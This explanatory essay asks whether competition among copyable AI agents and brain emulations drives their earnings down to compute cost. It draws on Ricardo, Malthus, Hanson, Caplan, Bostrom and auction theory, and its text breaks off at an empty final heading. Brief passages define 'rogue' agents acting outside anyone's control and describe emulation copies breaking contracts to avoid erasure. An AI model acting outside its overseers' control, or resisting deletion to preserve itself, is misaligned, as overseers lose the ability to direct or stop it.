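# Competition among AI agents and whether it drives their earnings down to the cost of compute

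## The claim and the economics behind it

An AI agent is an AI model set up to carry out multi-step tasks with little or no human direction. Agents write code, answer customers, review contracts and trade, and companies sell that work online. Because an agent is software, anyone with its files and enough computing power can start many copies within minutes. Economists have long predicted that when sellers can multiply this easily, competition drives the price down to the cost of doing the work. Agents would then earn only about enough to pay for the computers they run on.

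The claim is that when many agents can do the same task equally well, and anyone can start more of them at will, the price of the task falls to the running cost of the agents that do it. Running cost includes compute cost (the market price of the computing power the task uses), any fee to the model's owner, and the other outlays needed to deliver the work. A seller who owns the machines counts what they would fetch if rented out. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists the costs of inference (running a trained model to produce output), outside tools, cloud servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. *The Headless Firm* (2026) adds the expected cost of mistakes, which it puts at orders of magnitude above the compute bill for signing contracts or settling payments. The ratio must vary enormously from task to task, but a seller who has to make good its errors needs to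 include their expected cost in its price.

### One task in round numbers

Suppose an AI agent turns a batch of a hundred scanned invoices into a clean spreadsheet. Each batch requires 60 cents of compute, a 20-cent charge from the model's owner, and another 20 cents for failed attempts, storage and payment fees. The marginal cost, meaning the extra cost of doing one more batch, is $1. The seller also spends $1,000 a month on testing and upkeep for each set-up, which can handle at most 10,000 batches a month. At full capacity, this adds 10 cents a batch, bringing the average cost to $1.10.

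Suppose the going price is $5, because until recently people did the work. Each batch then leaves a surplus (what the agent earns minus its running cost) of $3.90, and a busy set-up clears $39,000 a month. Others can rent a server and do the same, which economists call free entry. The newcomers charge $4 to win customers, then $3. *Entry and Exit Decisions in the Long Run*, an OpenStax textbook chapter, explains that sellers keep arriving as long as there is profit to be made, and the price settles at the lowest average cost, here $1.10. Below that, sellers fail to recover their thousand dollars and some leave. Below $1, they lose money on every batch and would do better to refuse the work.

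A seller making zero economic profit still earns an ordinary return, because economists count what the seller's money, machines and time could have earned elsewhere as a cost.

Suppose a few sellers run their machines beside a hydroelectric dam, where cheap power lowers their cost to 70 cents a batch. If they cannot serve every customer, buyers also need the $1.10 sellers, and the price stays at $1.10 for everyone. The sellers at the dam keep the extra 40 cents a batch. This is economic rent, income above what is needed to keep a resource in its present use, earned because the resource is scarce or protected. The economist David Ricardo developed the idea for farmland. *Ricardo*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Toronto, explains that the cost of the last bushel grown on the worst land in use sets the price of grain, and better land earns the difference. Ricardo thought landlords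 would take all of that difference because they could evict tenants who withheld it. The notes add that, in practice, landlords and tenants usually shared it according to their bargaining power.

The same contest takes place at the dam. If the site's owner can raise its charge by 40 cents a batch, the agents there have the same $1.10 running cost as all the others, and the rent they were earning goes to the owner.

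The example assumes that costs stay the same as sellers enter the market, which may not hold. OpenStax notes that when entrants compete for a scarce input, they raise costs for every seller, and the price settles higher than before. Chips and electricity can be scarce in this way, so the level at which agents' pay settles depends on the price of compute.

### What the claim leaves open

In *Who Prices Cognitive Labor in the Age of Agents?*, Zhu (2026) argues that the supply of agents is limited and their pay need not fall to zero, even though copying an agent's file costs almost nothing. Zhu describes an agent as a technology for turning computing power into work, and chip factories, electricity, water and land all limit how much computing power there is. Running each copy therefore still costs money, which is why the invoice price stops falling at $1.10.

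Nor does the claim say that human wages fall to the same level. Zhu derives a ceiling for the hourly human wage W on a task that agents can also do:

W ≤ λ × k × r

Here r is the hourly rent of a processor, k is the number of processor-hours needed for one hour of agent work, and λ is the number of agent-hours that match one human hour. If a person's hour costs more than λ × k × r, the employer buys agent-hours instead, so that amount is a ceiling on the wage for the task. Zhu illustrates this with 2024–2025 prices. If an H100 (a data-centre processor made by Nvidia) rents for $2 an hour, an agent-hour takes one processor-hour, and people and agents are equally productive, the ceiling is $2. A small model that needs a twentieth of the compute lowers it to 10 cents. The ceiling holds only where an agent's work can fully replace a person's, and someone offered $2 an hour to process invoices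 can look for work that agents do badly.

A separate dispute concerns what happens if no such work remains. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, considers artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can replace people in every kind of labour. Wages could then fall to the cost of the AI's energy needs, which could be far lower than a human's. Barnett guesses that there is a one-in-three chance of human wages falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two-in-three chance within 100, but notes that people might live well on dividends or state support. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, also ties wages to the compute needed to reproduce a person's work, but concludes that average wages end up higher than before such AI existed.

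Barnett and Restrepo disagree about scarcity. Barnett assumes that land and energy eventually run short, so each additional worker, human or artificial, adds less than the one before. In Restrepo's model, compute grows without bound and no fixed resource limits output, so a unit of compute keeps its value, and so does the human work that saves compute. In Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, wages rise or collapse depending on how fast automation proceeds relative to capital accumulation. All of these results depend on assumptions about the rest of the economy that the claim about agents' pay does not need.

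Compute suppliers and model owners can still do very well, and buyers benefit from lower prices. At $1.10 a batch, the invoice business pays 60 cents to its compute supplier and 20 cents to the model's owner, and its buyers get work that used to cost them $5. In Restrepo's model, compute's share of all income approaches 100% in the long run. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) finds the same tendency across the standard models of automation, with the owners of the machines collecting the income as labour's share shrinks.

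### Malthus, Ricardo and Lassalle

Malthus first made the argument about people, in *Essay on Population* (1798). He assumed that people need food and that the passion between the sexes will stay much as it is. He argued that population, left unchecked, grows by multiplication while food grows only by addition. He imagined a country whose food comfortably supports seven million people. The population reaches seven and a half or eight million before harvests have grown to match. More labourers compete for the same work, so wages fall while food prices rise, and hardship discourages marriage until the population stops growing. Meanwhile, cheap labour encourages farmers to plough new land. Food production catches up, life becomes tolerable, and the cycle begins again. The prediction depends on population rising whenever living gets easier, and on food output being unable to grow faster than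 population.

In *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817), Ricardo called this resting point the natural price of labour. It is the wage at which workers can support themselves and replace their own numbers "without either increase or diminution". When the market wage is higher, workers have larger families, and the extra workers bring the wage back down. When it is lower, the workforce shrinks until the wage recovers. Ricardo qualified this more than his reputation suggests. He thought the natural price depended on custom as well as biology, so an English labourer who could afford only potatoes and a mud cabin would have thought his wage below the natural rate. He also thought the market wage could stay above the natural one indefinitely if capital, and with it the demand for workers, kept growing. He expected this in new settlements with plenty of fertile land, and expected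 it to end as the good land ran out.

In *Socialist View of the Results of the Free Market Economy*, an open letter of 1863 to a workers' committee in Leipzig, the German socialist Lassalle kept the idea that custom sets the floor for wages but dropped the exception that allowed them to stay above it for long. He called the result an "iron and cruel law" that keeps the average wage close to subsistence. Higher pay leads to more marriages and more workers, which pushes wages back down, while lower pay leads to emigration and celibacy, which reduce the number of workers and push wages back up. Everything workers produce beyond their subsistence goes to the employer.

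*The Socialism of to-day* objected to the law on the grounds that comfort lowers wages only if workers respond by having far more children, which most of the observed facts seemed to contradict. Bernstein, in *Ferdinand Lassalle*, added that the law assumes that supply and demand move wholly freely in the labour market, and that it belonged to an age of small workshops.

English records support the mechanism behind the iron law of wages, but they also show that it was weak. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) reconstructs wages, population and productivity from 1250 onwards. Plague halved the population between 1300 and 1450, and real wages rose substantially. As the population recovered, wages fell, and by 1630 both were almost exactly back at their 1300 levels. But a doubling of real incomes raised population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points per decade,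 and after a plague the population took more than a century to regain half its losses. Because population responded so slowly, even modest productivity growth could keep wages well above their old level for generations.

After 1800, England's output grew faster than its population, and real wages rose where Malthus's reasoning predicted a fall. According to CORE Econ's *Growth*, the population rose from 9.1 million in 1805 to 19.7 million in 1865, while an index of real wages rose from 72 to 100. Wages stayed flat until about 1830 even though productivity was rising, and CORE Econ attributes the later gains to the factories' demand for labour, limits on child labour, trade unions and the vote.

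Falling birth rates then made the escape last. In *The Demographic Transition and the Emergence of Sustained Economic Growth*, Galor traces the fall to industry's growing need for educated workers. Once population growth slowed, rising productivity increased income per person, whereas earlier it had mostly increased the population.

### What carries over to software

The economist Robin Hanson applied this reasoning to emulations, hypothetical working copies of human brains run on computers, before there were AI agents to hire. It fits agents better than it ever fit people. People start another agent because they expect to make money from it, so there is no equivalent of parents choosing smaller families as they grew richer. Agents also need no childhood, because a developer trains the model once and every copy starts work with the full skill of the original. An adjustment that took more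 than a century in medieval England could take an afternoon with agents, if there are machines free to run the copies.

Copying also deprives agents of an income that people can earn, the rent on rare talent. The Toronto notes give the example of a film star, who earns a large rent but can make only so many films. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) points out that a single successful agent can work in many jobs at once. Unless somebody controls the copying, the agent's talent stops being rare and no longer earns rent.

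Ricardo's floor on wages also applies to agents, because an agent stops running when nobody pays for its compute, just as a labourer cannot work without food. His customary comforts have a loose counterpart in the amount of inference buyers expect for each task. *The Headless Firm* argues that as inference gets cheaper, buyers want more of it per task, for longer reasoning and more checking. The cost of acceptable work may therefore fall more slowly than the cost of a single computation.

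Demand might outgrow the number of agents for a while, as output outgrew the population after 1800. But the supply of agents could also grow quickly. Ricardo reckoned that a human population could double in 25 years under favourable conditions, while Barnett notes that the world's stock of computing power routinely doubles every few years and that AI workers could multiply at least as fast as their hardware. If demand did run ahead, the machines would be scarce. English labourers grew richer after the Black Death because they owned the labour that had become scarce, but an agent has to rent the hardware it runs on, and a shortage would raise that rent.

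The remaining conditions concern the work and the sellers. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) predicts the strongest pressure on prices where output is standardized and cheap to check, and buyers will accept "good enough". The sellers must also be alike. In the bidding model of *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026), the winner's expected gain is zero when the bidders are identical, but a margin returns once they differ in running cost, reliability or access to data. Processing a batch of invoices comes close to meeting all these conditions, while negotiating a merger meets hardly any.

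### Owned, ownerless and rogue agents

A buyer of invoice work sees a price and a spreadsheet, and has no particular reason to ask who gets the money. Competition therefore puts the same pressure on every agent in the market, but who gets the money determines who gains from any surplus and who bears a loss.

An owned agent's earnings belong to a person or company. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes the usual arrangement on blockchain networks, where the agent is paid into its own digital wallet and buys its own computing power, while a person holds the controlling keys, sets the goal and "harvests the surplus". An agent is ownerless if no person or company collects its earnings. Its owner may have died without passing on the keys, leaving software that goes on earning and paying its bills. In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, Fagan (2026) imagines an automated newsletter that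 keeps publishing and taking payments after the record of its ownership is lost. Fagan proposes that the law award such software to the first party that takes control of it. Under that rule, an agent might not stay ownerless for long.

A rogue agent is one acting outside the control of anyone entitled to direct it. Ownership is a separate question of who receives the agent's earnings. If a thief copies a company's agent and pockets what it earns, the copy is rogue even though a person profits from it. An agent whose developer lets it keep all its earnings, but can still switch it off, is ownerless but not rogue.

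Some cases are likely to fall between owned and ownerless agents. Qu and colleagues sketch three arrangements for an agent that copies itself. Each copy may keep its own wallet and all its revenue, which makes it ownerless. All the copies may share one wallet with the developer. Or each copy may keep a private wallet and pay the developer part of its surplus, as a kind of tax, once its balance exceeds a threshold. They expect the two arrangements that pay the developer to appear early because developers want to be paid. The first self-funding agents would then be at least partly owned, even if they ran independently.

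Ownership could also affect costs. Fagan warns that ownerless agents might avoid tax and so undercut owned agents that offer the same service. The size of this advantage depends on the type of tax. An income tax takes a share of profit, and at a price of $1.10 the invoice seller makes only an ordinary return, so avoiding the tax would save it little. A sales tax applies to the whole $1.10, so an agent that avoided it could charge less than any rival that paid it.

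## Why copyable workers would earn little more than subsistence

Robin Hanson begins his argument about pay in *If Uploads Come First* (1994) by supposing that scientists learn to model the small parts of a brain, such as cells and synapses, while still understanding little about how the whole brain thinks. They could then record every part of one person's brain and run the resulting model, called an emulation, on a computer. The emulation would behave as that person did, with the same skills and the same wish to go on living. Anyone who bought a second computer could run a second copy.

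Hanson expected emulations to come first because he thought AI was hard. In an io9 interview, *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, he estimated that at the pace of the previous twenty years, machines would need two to four centuries to match people in most areas of AI. AI agents arrived first instead, but his argument about wages still applies because it depends on cheap copying and on somebody's willingness to copy, whatever kind of mind the computer is running.

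### The contract lawyer

Hanson gives the example of an emulated contract lawyer who is told that somebody will pay for a copy of her. The original would keep her job, spouse and possessions, while the copy would start with nothing. Hanson assumes that she doesn't care whether the world contains more people like her, so she decides only by whether the copy would find its life worth living. That depends mainly on what contract lawyers earn, because the copy could practise contract law from its first day. She agrees if the copy's income would be above some minimum.

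The copy also needs a computer to run on, and it can borrow the money for one. If lawyers earn well above her minimum, the copy can repay the loan out of its wages and still be glad to exist. A lender can therefore make money by creating a copy that has no savings or benefactor.

Suppose contract lawyers earn $100,000 a year. A copy of one lawyer would need $5,000 a year for loan repayments and electricity, and she thinks its life would be worth living with another $20,000 to spend. She therefore agrees to be copied as long as each copy can expect to earn at least $25,000. At $100,000, she and the lender both gain from each new copy, so they make more. The extra lawyers compete for clients and push fees down, and the copying continues until a copy's expected income falls to $25,000. Her minimum will be somewhat lower if she enjoys the company of people like herself, or somewhat higher if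 she resents the competition, and the wage at which copying stops will change accordingly.

Hanson admits that most emulations might refuse to reason this way. In an ordinary labour market, their refusal would keep wages up. If 997 of a thousand lawyers turn down any job under $100,000, the other three can fill only three posts, and clients have to pay $100,000 to fill the rest. But if those three allow copying, they and their copies can fill every post, and the 997 refusals have almost no effect on the wage.

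Suppose the three have minimums of $60,000, $40,000 and $25,000. All three make copies while the wage is above $60,000. The first stops at $60,000 and the second at $40,000, while the third continues until the wage nears $25,000. By then most of the original lawyers have lost their work. There are more contract lawyers than ever, but a large share are copies of one person.

The final drop in the wage, from $40,000 to $25,000, is less certain. Nobody else is making copies at those wages, so the third lawyer and her copies could act together to limit their numbers and hold the wage just under $40,000. It falls to $25,000 only if her copies decide separately and each is willing to make another, or if somebody else has a minimum almost as low. Hanson explains in a footnote that by "a few" willing emulations he means enough of them that they cannot effectively conspire to keep wages high.

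Hanson expected the wage to fall below $25,000. Few people today would work for bare subsistence, so if attitudes never changed, the wage would stop at the lowest pay any lawyer would accept. But copying would multiply the people willing to accept the least, and they would soon make up most of the workforce. Lenders would speed this up by looking for capable candidates with "extreme and pliable values", who would be the most likely to repay. The wage would stop falling at subsistence, where any further cut would reduce a worker's output so much that the worker could not earn even the lower wage.

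Subsistence in this sense need not mean misery. Hanson expected spending on rest or training to continue wherever it improved work enough to cover its cost, and he expected emulations who copied themselves too eagerly to lose money and eventually die out. He also meant pay per unit of work, so a lawyer who drafts twice as many contracts in a day still earns twice as much.

Emulations would take over some jobs later than others. Early emulations would lack good bodies, so Hanson thought janitors would be safer than programmers. Copies of one mind also think alike, which is a handicap in creative trades but could be an advantage in contract law, where a client who liked one copy knows what to expect from the next. New workers would still have to learn each job from colleagues, most of them human at first, which would take time however fast the emulations ran.

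### Paying for training

If the wage covers only a lawyer's computer and electricity, nobody can recover the cost of training her. Hanson allowed for this in the io9 interview, where he described the wage in each type of job once factories can turn out the hardware quickly. In symbols:

w = h + T/N + e

Here h is the cost of renting and running the hardware for one worker, T is the cost of training an emulation for the job, and N is the number of trained copies that share the training cost. The extra payoff needed to get two productive emulations to compete for the same type of job is e. Hanson gave no figures, so suppose, as an example, that the hardware costs $5,000 a year, the training costs $10 million and stays useful for one year, and the extra payoff is $100 per copy.

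| Trained copies | Hardware | Training per copy | Extra payoff | Yearly wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $5,000 | $100,000 | $100 | $105,100 |
| 1,000 | $5,000 | $10,000 | $100 | $15,100 |
| 10,000 | $5,000 | $1,000 | $100 | $6,100 |
| 1,000,000 | $5,000 | $10 | $100 | $5,110 |

With a hundred copies, nearly the whole wage repays the cost of training, but with a million, the wage is about 2% above the cost of the hardware. Copyable workers would therefore earn close to subsistence in mass occupations. In small specialities the price of their work would stay well above subsistence, but most of the difference would go to whoever had paid for the training rather than to the worker.

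Hanson expected the number of copies to be large. In his IEEE Spectrum article *Economics Of The Singularity*, he guessed that the first emulation might cost many billions of dollars to build, the first copy millions, and the millionth copy thousands or less. Firms would train a few machines intensively and copy only the best.

The formula has no term for talent, because copying makes rare talent plentiful. In *The Age of Em*, his 2016 book about an economy of emulations, Hanson argues that employers would therefore hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than they do now, when they limit their hiring of lawyers because lawyers cost more than janitors. The economist Bryan Caplan reproduces the passage on Econlib.

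Even the hardware cost could fall. An emulation that works for eight hours and rests for sixteen occupies a computer all day, while a copy that ends after an eight-hour shift occupies it for a third of that time. Hanson thought this saving was so large that most workers would be short-lived copies. In the example, it would cut the hardware cost of a year of eight-hour shifts from $5,000 to about $1,700.

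### Copy families and their prices

The number of copies that share a training cost depends on how many rivals are in the market. Suppose clients need 10,000 contract lawyers, and training one costs $10 million. If one family of copies supplies them all, training adds $1,000 to each wage. If ten families each train their own lawyer and supply 1,000 copies, it adds $10,000. More competitors make the work more expensive to supply, so the market may support only a few.

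Competition between just two families could keep both from recovering their training costs. Once both have spent their $10 million, either one gains from any job that pays more than the hardware costs, so they undercut each other towards $5,000. A family that foresees this will not train a lawyer unless it expects a better outcome, which is presumably why Hanson's formula includes an extra payoff. For a costly skill, that payoff could be far more than the $100 in the table.

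Hanson had already noted in 1994 that training an emulation is like writing software, where companies charge well above marginal cost to recover a large initial investment. To keep its price up, a family of copies might decide centrally how many copies to make, rather than leave the decision to each member. His later work calls these families clans. A clan pays for its members' training and marketing and takes a fraction of their wages in return. A member may make a copy to fill a new job only if the job pays enough to cover the clan's share.

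A reader on Overcoming Bias, Hanson's blog, doubted that such contracts would hold. The reader argued that whenever computer time became available, emulations would bid everything they could earn with it. A copy facing erasure would rather work for a cent less than the clan's rate than stop existing, and a single defector who allowed copying could wipe out the clan's margin. The reader noted that *The Age of Em* puts wages at about double the cost of hardware and argued that they should equal it. Hanson answered that clans need these contracts to cover their fixed costs, and that clans without them would go bankrupt, leaving only the clans that had them.

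At double the hardware cost, the lawyers in the example would earn $10,000, which is enough to repay their training if there are about two thousand of them. Hanson is right that training will continue only if somebody limits undercutting, but this does not show that a clan could enforce its rules on a member who would rather break a contract than die. If it could not, workers in a trade might keep using their old training, and earn little more than their hardware cost, until their skills went out of date. Theft would also push prices down to that level, and Hanson warned in 1994 that if pirates stole one copy of an emulation, there might eventually be millions of illicit copies.

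A clan whose workers are better than any rival's can also charge more for them. Hanson estimated, by analogy with a ratio between present-day fortunes, that the extra income could pay for about one more hour of leisure a day for each worker. When a reader asked why the clan's owners would spend the money on leisure, Hanson agreed that they might spend it on something else.

### Wages that rise before they fall

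The wage formula describes where pay settles. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, modelled the path towards that point as computers get cheaper. Total output Y depends on labour L, ordinary computers M and all other capital K:

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

A is the general level of technology, and the exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input. Labour is human work H plus the work U of machines that can fully replace people.

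While such machines are too expensive to build, U is zero and the human wage is α × Y/H, a fixed fraction of output per person. Cheaper computers raise output, so they raise wages. Eventually it becomes worthwhile to build machine workers. Investors can then put their money into either an ordinary computer or a machine worker, and they favour whichever pays more until the two pay the same. From then on the wage is:

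w = (I + d) × P

P is the price of a machine that does one worker's job, I is the interest rate, and d is the rate at which computer prices are falling. The rental part of the hardware cost h in the wage formula must cover interest on the money tied up in the machine and the machine's loss of value. The model leaves out wear and electricity.

Suppose such a machine costs $10,000, computer prices halve every two years (a continuous rate of about 35% a year), and the interest rate is 50%, since rates would be high in an economy growing this fast. The wage is then $8,500 a year. Two years later, the machine costs $5,000 and the wage is $4,250.

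With Hanson's deliberately conservative figures, output grows by 4.3% a year before machines replace people and by 45% a year afterwards, so it doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years. Each machine's income still falls, because the number of machines grows faster than output.

In a second version of the model, computers take over one type of job after another, starting where people have the smallest advantage. Cheap computers in those jobs make the work people still do more valuable. The change can still be quick. In one of Hanson's examples, computers go from doing a quarter of all types of job to doing three-quarters in four years. Human wages may keep rising even after that if customers insist on a human for some services, but machines' earnings still follow the price of computers.

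The steady fall in wages follows from the assumption that computers keep getting cheaper. If their price levelled off, wages would stop falling, and a machine would earn the interest on its own purchase price. Hanson obtains the same wage whether machines borrow to buy their hardware or belong to someone. In the IEEE Spectrum essay he also considered illegal workers and free tenants who face eviction if they miss the rent, and thought his conclusions would change little across these cases.

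### Caplan's objections

Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's, attacked much of *The Age of Em* but largely accepted its conclusion about pay. In *What the Future Holds*, on Econlib, he summarised their agreement as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots". Intelligent machines would earn only subsistence, while people would live well above it, as the economist Julian Simon would have expected, because they would own the land, the capital and the machines. Hanson had made the same forecast in Angle Journal's *Brain Emulation Economies* (2015), which predicted that most people would retire and live on their investments once an emulation rented for much less than a human needs to survive.

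Hanson and Caplan disagreed about consent. In Hanson's example, the lawyer decides for herself whether to allow a copy. In his Econlib review of the book, Caplan asked why employers would not choose the most "robot-like" people to copy, humble workaholics with little private life. Caplan (2016) then argued that most emulations would in effect be slaves. Neither the law nor most people would regard them as human, and humans would decide at the start whose brains to copy and what conditions the copies woke up in. Slave owners have usually had trouble finding out how much a worker can do, but the owner of an emulation could run a few dozen copies, threaten them with death, see what they achieved, and hold every other copy to that standard.

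Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that threats of pain seem to help only with the most routine and physical work. He argued that the best model for emulations is the few hundred most productive people alive, and that nobody gets good work out of them by torture. Caplan answered on Econlib (2016) that this evidence comes from workers who are free to quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists could not leave, feared execution, and delivered a bomb quickly.

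Another reader, Peter McCluskey, pointed to a practical difficulty with Caplan's plan. Slavery has seldom worked well when owners left slaves unsupervised for years, and emulations could run so much faster than people that three or four years of their own time would pass between an owner's daily checks.

The outcome of this dispute matters greatly for the emulations but has little effect on the price of their work. If Caplan is right, the lawyer's minimum of $25,000 is irrelevant because owners don't need her consent. They can copy her until the price of her work falls to the cost of the hardware, without waiting for less demanding workers to multiply. If Hanson is right that good work requires rest and some contentment, providing them adds to the cost of running her, and the price settles a little higher. Hanson made a similar point in *My Questions For Bryan*, on Overcoming Bias, arguing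 that rapid population growth would push wages down however robot-like the workers were.

Caplan's objection to the growth forecasts could have more effect on wages. *The Age of Em* assumes an economy that doubles every month. Caplan answered that zoning, regulation and shortages of natural resources would get in the way, and that he would be amazed if emulations even doubled the world's growth rate. Hanson replied that farming and industry had eventually overcome similar obstacles. But the wage formula applies only once factories can make hardware quickly. If Caplan's bottlenecks slow the supply of computers, the price of an emulation's work stays high for longer, though the hardware's owner may collect the extra income.

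Bill Woolsey, commenting on Caplan's rejoinder, asked why anyone would want so many emulations. Software lacks the sexual desire that drives population growth in Malthus's account, and a company does not build computers just to house free programs. Hanson's lender, however, has a motive to create more emulations, which is profit. Woolsey is right that owners would make only as many workers as they had a use for, but that would still be enough to bring the wage down to cost, even if the population were smaller than the world's resources could support.

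### Bostrom on competing digital minds

The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered a similar world in *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group guide to the book, he assumes that no single power has taken over, cheap substitutes for human workers have arrived quickly, regulation is light and property is secure. Human labour then earns about what its substitutes cost, and all the income goes to capital, which includes the AIs themselves.

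Bostrom adds that if every new mind can draw on a common pool of money, the lineages that copy themselves most take the largest share, and the population grows until resources run short. Requiring parents to provide for their copies out of their own funds could prevent this. The requirement would do little for wages, because a few lineages willing to make poor copies could still fill all the jobs. But a mind that inherited capital would have something to live on besides its wage.

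Bostrom also follows the competition further than Hanson does. According to the guide's next instalment, *Superintelligence 18*, employers would often find it convenient to make a copy for one job and switch it off afterwards. Minds might outsource more and more of their thinking until they differed little from one another. They might not even be conscious, if conscious experience did not help them earn a living. Bostrom fears an advanced civilisation with nobody there to benefit from it. Competition removes every expense that does not raise a worker's earnings, and on Bostrom's account that could include the expense of a life worth living, without which Hanson's lawyer would never have agreed to a copy.

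### Workers with no minimum

An owner can put an AI agent to work without asking for its agreement. An ordinary commercial agent has no reservation wage (the lowest pay it will accept) and no wish to live that a lender could rely on. Hanson's argument therefore does not need workers' consent or the gradual selection of workers who will accept less. Caplan's way of measuring ability also applies, without the threats, because an owner can run dozens of copies on the same job and keep whichever set-up does best.

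An AI agent's work is also simpler to finance than an emulation's. An emulation has to borrow for its hardware and convince a lender that it will repay, whereas the seller of an agent's work can rent a server by the hour and give it up when orders stop. Because the agent needs no sleep, it occupies the hardware only while it is working, which is the saving Hanson expected from short-lived copies.

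The assumption that copiers act independently fits AI agents least well. When a developer keeps a model's files to itself, all the agents built on that model form one copy family headed by the developer, which has the control that the reader on Overcoming Bias doubted a clan could have. The copies run on machines that the developer controls or supervises, so no copy can leave and offer the same work for less. The developer can charge a fee for each use and recover its training costs, provided that rival developers do not force the fee down.

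Hundreds of businesses may still sell agents built on that one model. Competition between them removes their surplus but not the developer's fee, which they all pay, like the 20 cents a batch in the invoice example. In Hanson's formula, training costs are part of the worker's wage, but for an AI agent they are part of the running cost, and the money goes straight to the developer.

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it without paying a fee for each use. Nobody can limit the number of copies or collect a share of what they earn, so the price of the model's work can fall to the cost of compute and other expenses. Hanson foresaw something like this when he told io9 that most emulations would guard against theft, but that some would offer themselves as "open source ems", free to copy and ready for any task. Developers of closed models have to compete with open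 ones, so they can charge extra only for what their models do better. The problem of paying for training then returns, because a developer that earns nothing from copies needs some other reason to train the next model.

Hanson's doubts about standardised workers apply to agents too. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so a client who wants a second opinion gains little by hiring another copy and may pay more for a different model.

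An ownerless agent could resemble Hanson's lawyer more closely. If it were instructed to build up savings, it might turn down any job that did not pay some margin over its running cost. That margin would work like the lawyer's minimum, and it would affect the market as little as the 997 lawyers who refused to allow copies did, because clients would give the work to agents whose owners accepted less.

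## How bidding pushes the price of a single task towards cost

The discount code at a small online shop has stopped working, and the owner posts the repair on a freelance site. People usually charge $60 for a job like this. An AI agent can do it for $1, including compute and the model owner's fee, so its seller can bid $59, win the job and make a surplus of $58. The seller can make that surplus only until somebody else offers the same agent.

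### Two identical sellers

In 1883 the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand considered two sellers of the same product who compete only on price. Suppose each repair costs either seller $1, both charge $59, and they split the jobs evenly. Each then earns an average surplus of $29 per job posted. If one drops its price to $58, it wins every job and makes $57 on each, and the other gets no work until it cuts its price too. Undercutting stays profitable until the surplus is down to a cent or two, so the price ends at about $1, the marginal cost. At that point a seller who charged more would win no jobs, and one who charged less would lose money on every repair.

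Economists call this result a paradox because two sellers are enough to produce it. It requires that buyers see both prices and choose on price alone, and that each seller can take all the work. Human freelancers don't meet the last condition, because a programmer who undercuts everyone soon has a full schedule, and the remaining customers have to pay someone else's higher price. A seller of an agent's work can take on more customers by renting more servers, as long as servers are available.

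If one seller quits because $1 doesn't cover its fixed costs, the remaining seller can charge more, but not much more if its rival could return the same afternoon.

### Bidders with different costs

Sellers rarely have the same costs. One may use a cheaper model, and another may pay less for servers. Suppose the repair costs one seller $1.20 and the other $1.70. They undercut each other until the price reaches $1.70, when the higher-cost seller drops out. The other seller takes the job at about that price and keeps about 50 cents, the difference between the two lowest costs.

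That gap tends to shrink as more sellers bid. Suppose there are N of them, and each one's cost is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range of width d, whatever the others' costs are. Let x be the distance from the bottom of the range. The chance that one seller's cost lies above x is 1 − x/d, so the chance that all N costs do is (1 − x/d)^N. Adding up this chance over the whole range gives the average distance of the lowest cost from the bottom:

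∫₀ᵈ (1 − x/d)^N dx = d/(N + 1)

There is also a way to see this without calculus. The N costs cut the range into N + 1 gaps, and all the gaps have the same average length, d/(N + 1). The lowest cost is one gap from the bottom on average and the next-lowest is two gaps up. The winner's expected margin is the difference:

2d/(N + 1) − d/(N + 1) = d/(N + 1)

If the repair costs between $1 and $2 depending on the seller, d is $1 and the averages are as follows.

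| Bidders | Winner's cost | Price | Winner's margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.33 | $1.67 | 33 cents |
| 10 | $1.09 | $1.18 | 9 cents |
| 100 | $1.01 | $1.02 | 1 cent |

With sealed bids, the winner's margin also averages d/(N + 1). A seller who can't see the other bids has to guess how much to add to its cost. If costs are spread evenly, it does best to add the difference between its cost and the top of the range, divided by N. With one rival, a seller whose cost is $1.20 would bid $1.60.

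Bidding also costs something, because an agent has to read the job and prepare an offer. Each seller wins one time in N, so before it knows its own cost it can expect to make d/(N(N + 1)) from entering. If preparing a bid takes a cent of compute, a ninth bidder gains by entering, since each of the nine can expect 1.1 cents. A tenth would lose by entering, because the expected amount would fall to 0.9 cents. The winner's margin therefore stays at about 10 cents instead of falling to 1 cent, but the nine sellers together spend 9 cents bidding for it.

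### Why a thousand copies count as one

With a thousand bidders, the formula gives a margin of a tenth of a cent. But it assumes that each bidder has a separate cost, so it doesn't apply to a thousand copies of one agent, which all have the same cost.

Suppose each copy can do the repair for $1.20 and the next-cheapest agent needs $1.70. If one company runs all the copies, it has no reason to underbid itself, so the price stays just under $1.70 and the company keeps about 50 cents a job, whether it has one copy or a thousand. If separate sellers run the copies, they undercut one another, as Bertrand described, until the price falls to $1.20 and they keep nothing. The buyer then gets the 50 cents if the model is open-weight, but the developer of a closed model can take almost all of it by raising its fee.

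Neither outcome depends on the number of copies once at least two independent sellers have one. In the formula, N has to count agents with different costs, because a new kind of agent can narrow the gap between the best and the next best, while another copy of the best one does not change it.

The gap can be large even among the leading models. The testing firm Artificial Analysis compared three coding agents in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 59 on the firm's coding index at an average cost of $6.86 a task. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 both scored 58, at $12.61 and $15.47. If these were the only three agents and a customer considered their work equally good, the only seller with access to Gemini could charge almost $12.61 a task and keep almost $5.75. But Google sells access to the public, so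 a second seller could soon push the price down towards $6.86.

These figures are what developers charge for their models, and their compute costs may be quite different. On a broader set of tests, Neon cost about 17% less per task than Google's previous model, Gemini 4 Carbon, even though it produced about 15% more text. As Artificial Analysis explains, the saving came entirely from Google's lower list prices. Anthropic could narrow the gap by cutting its prices too, if its compute costs leave room. Such gaps may not last long anyway, since Neon was Google's fourth model in seven weeks.

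### Paying for failed attempts

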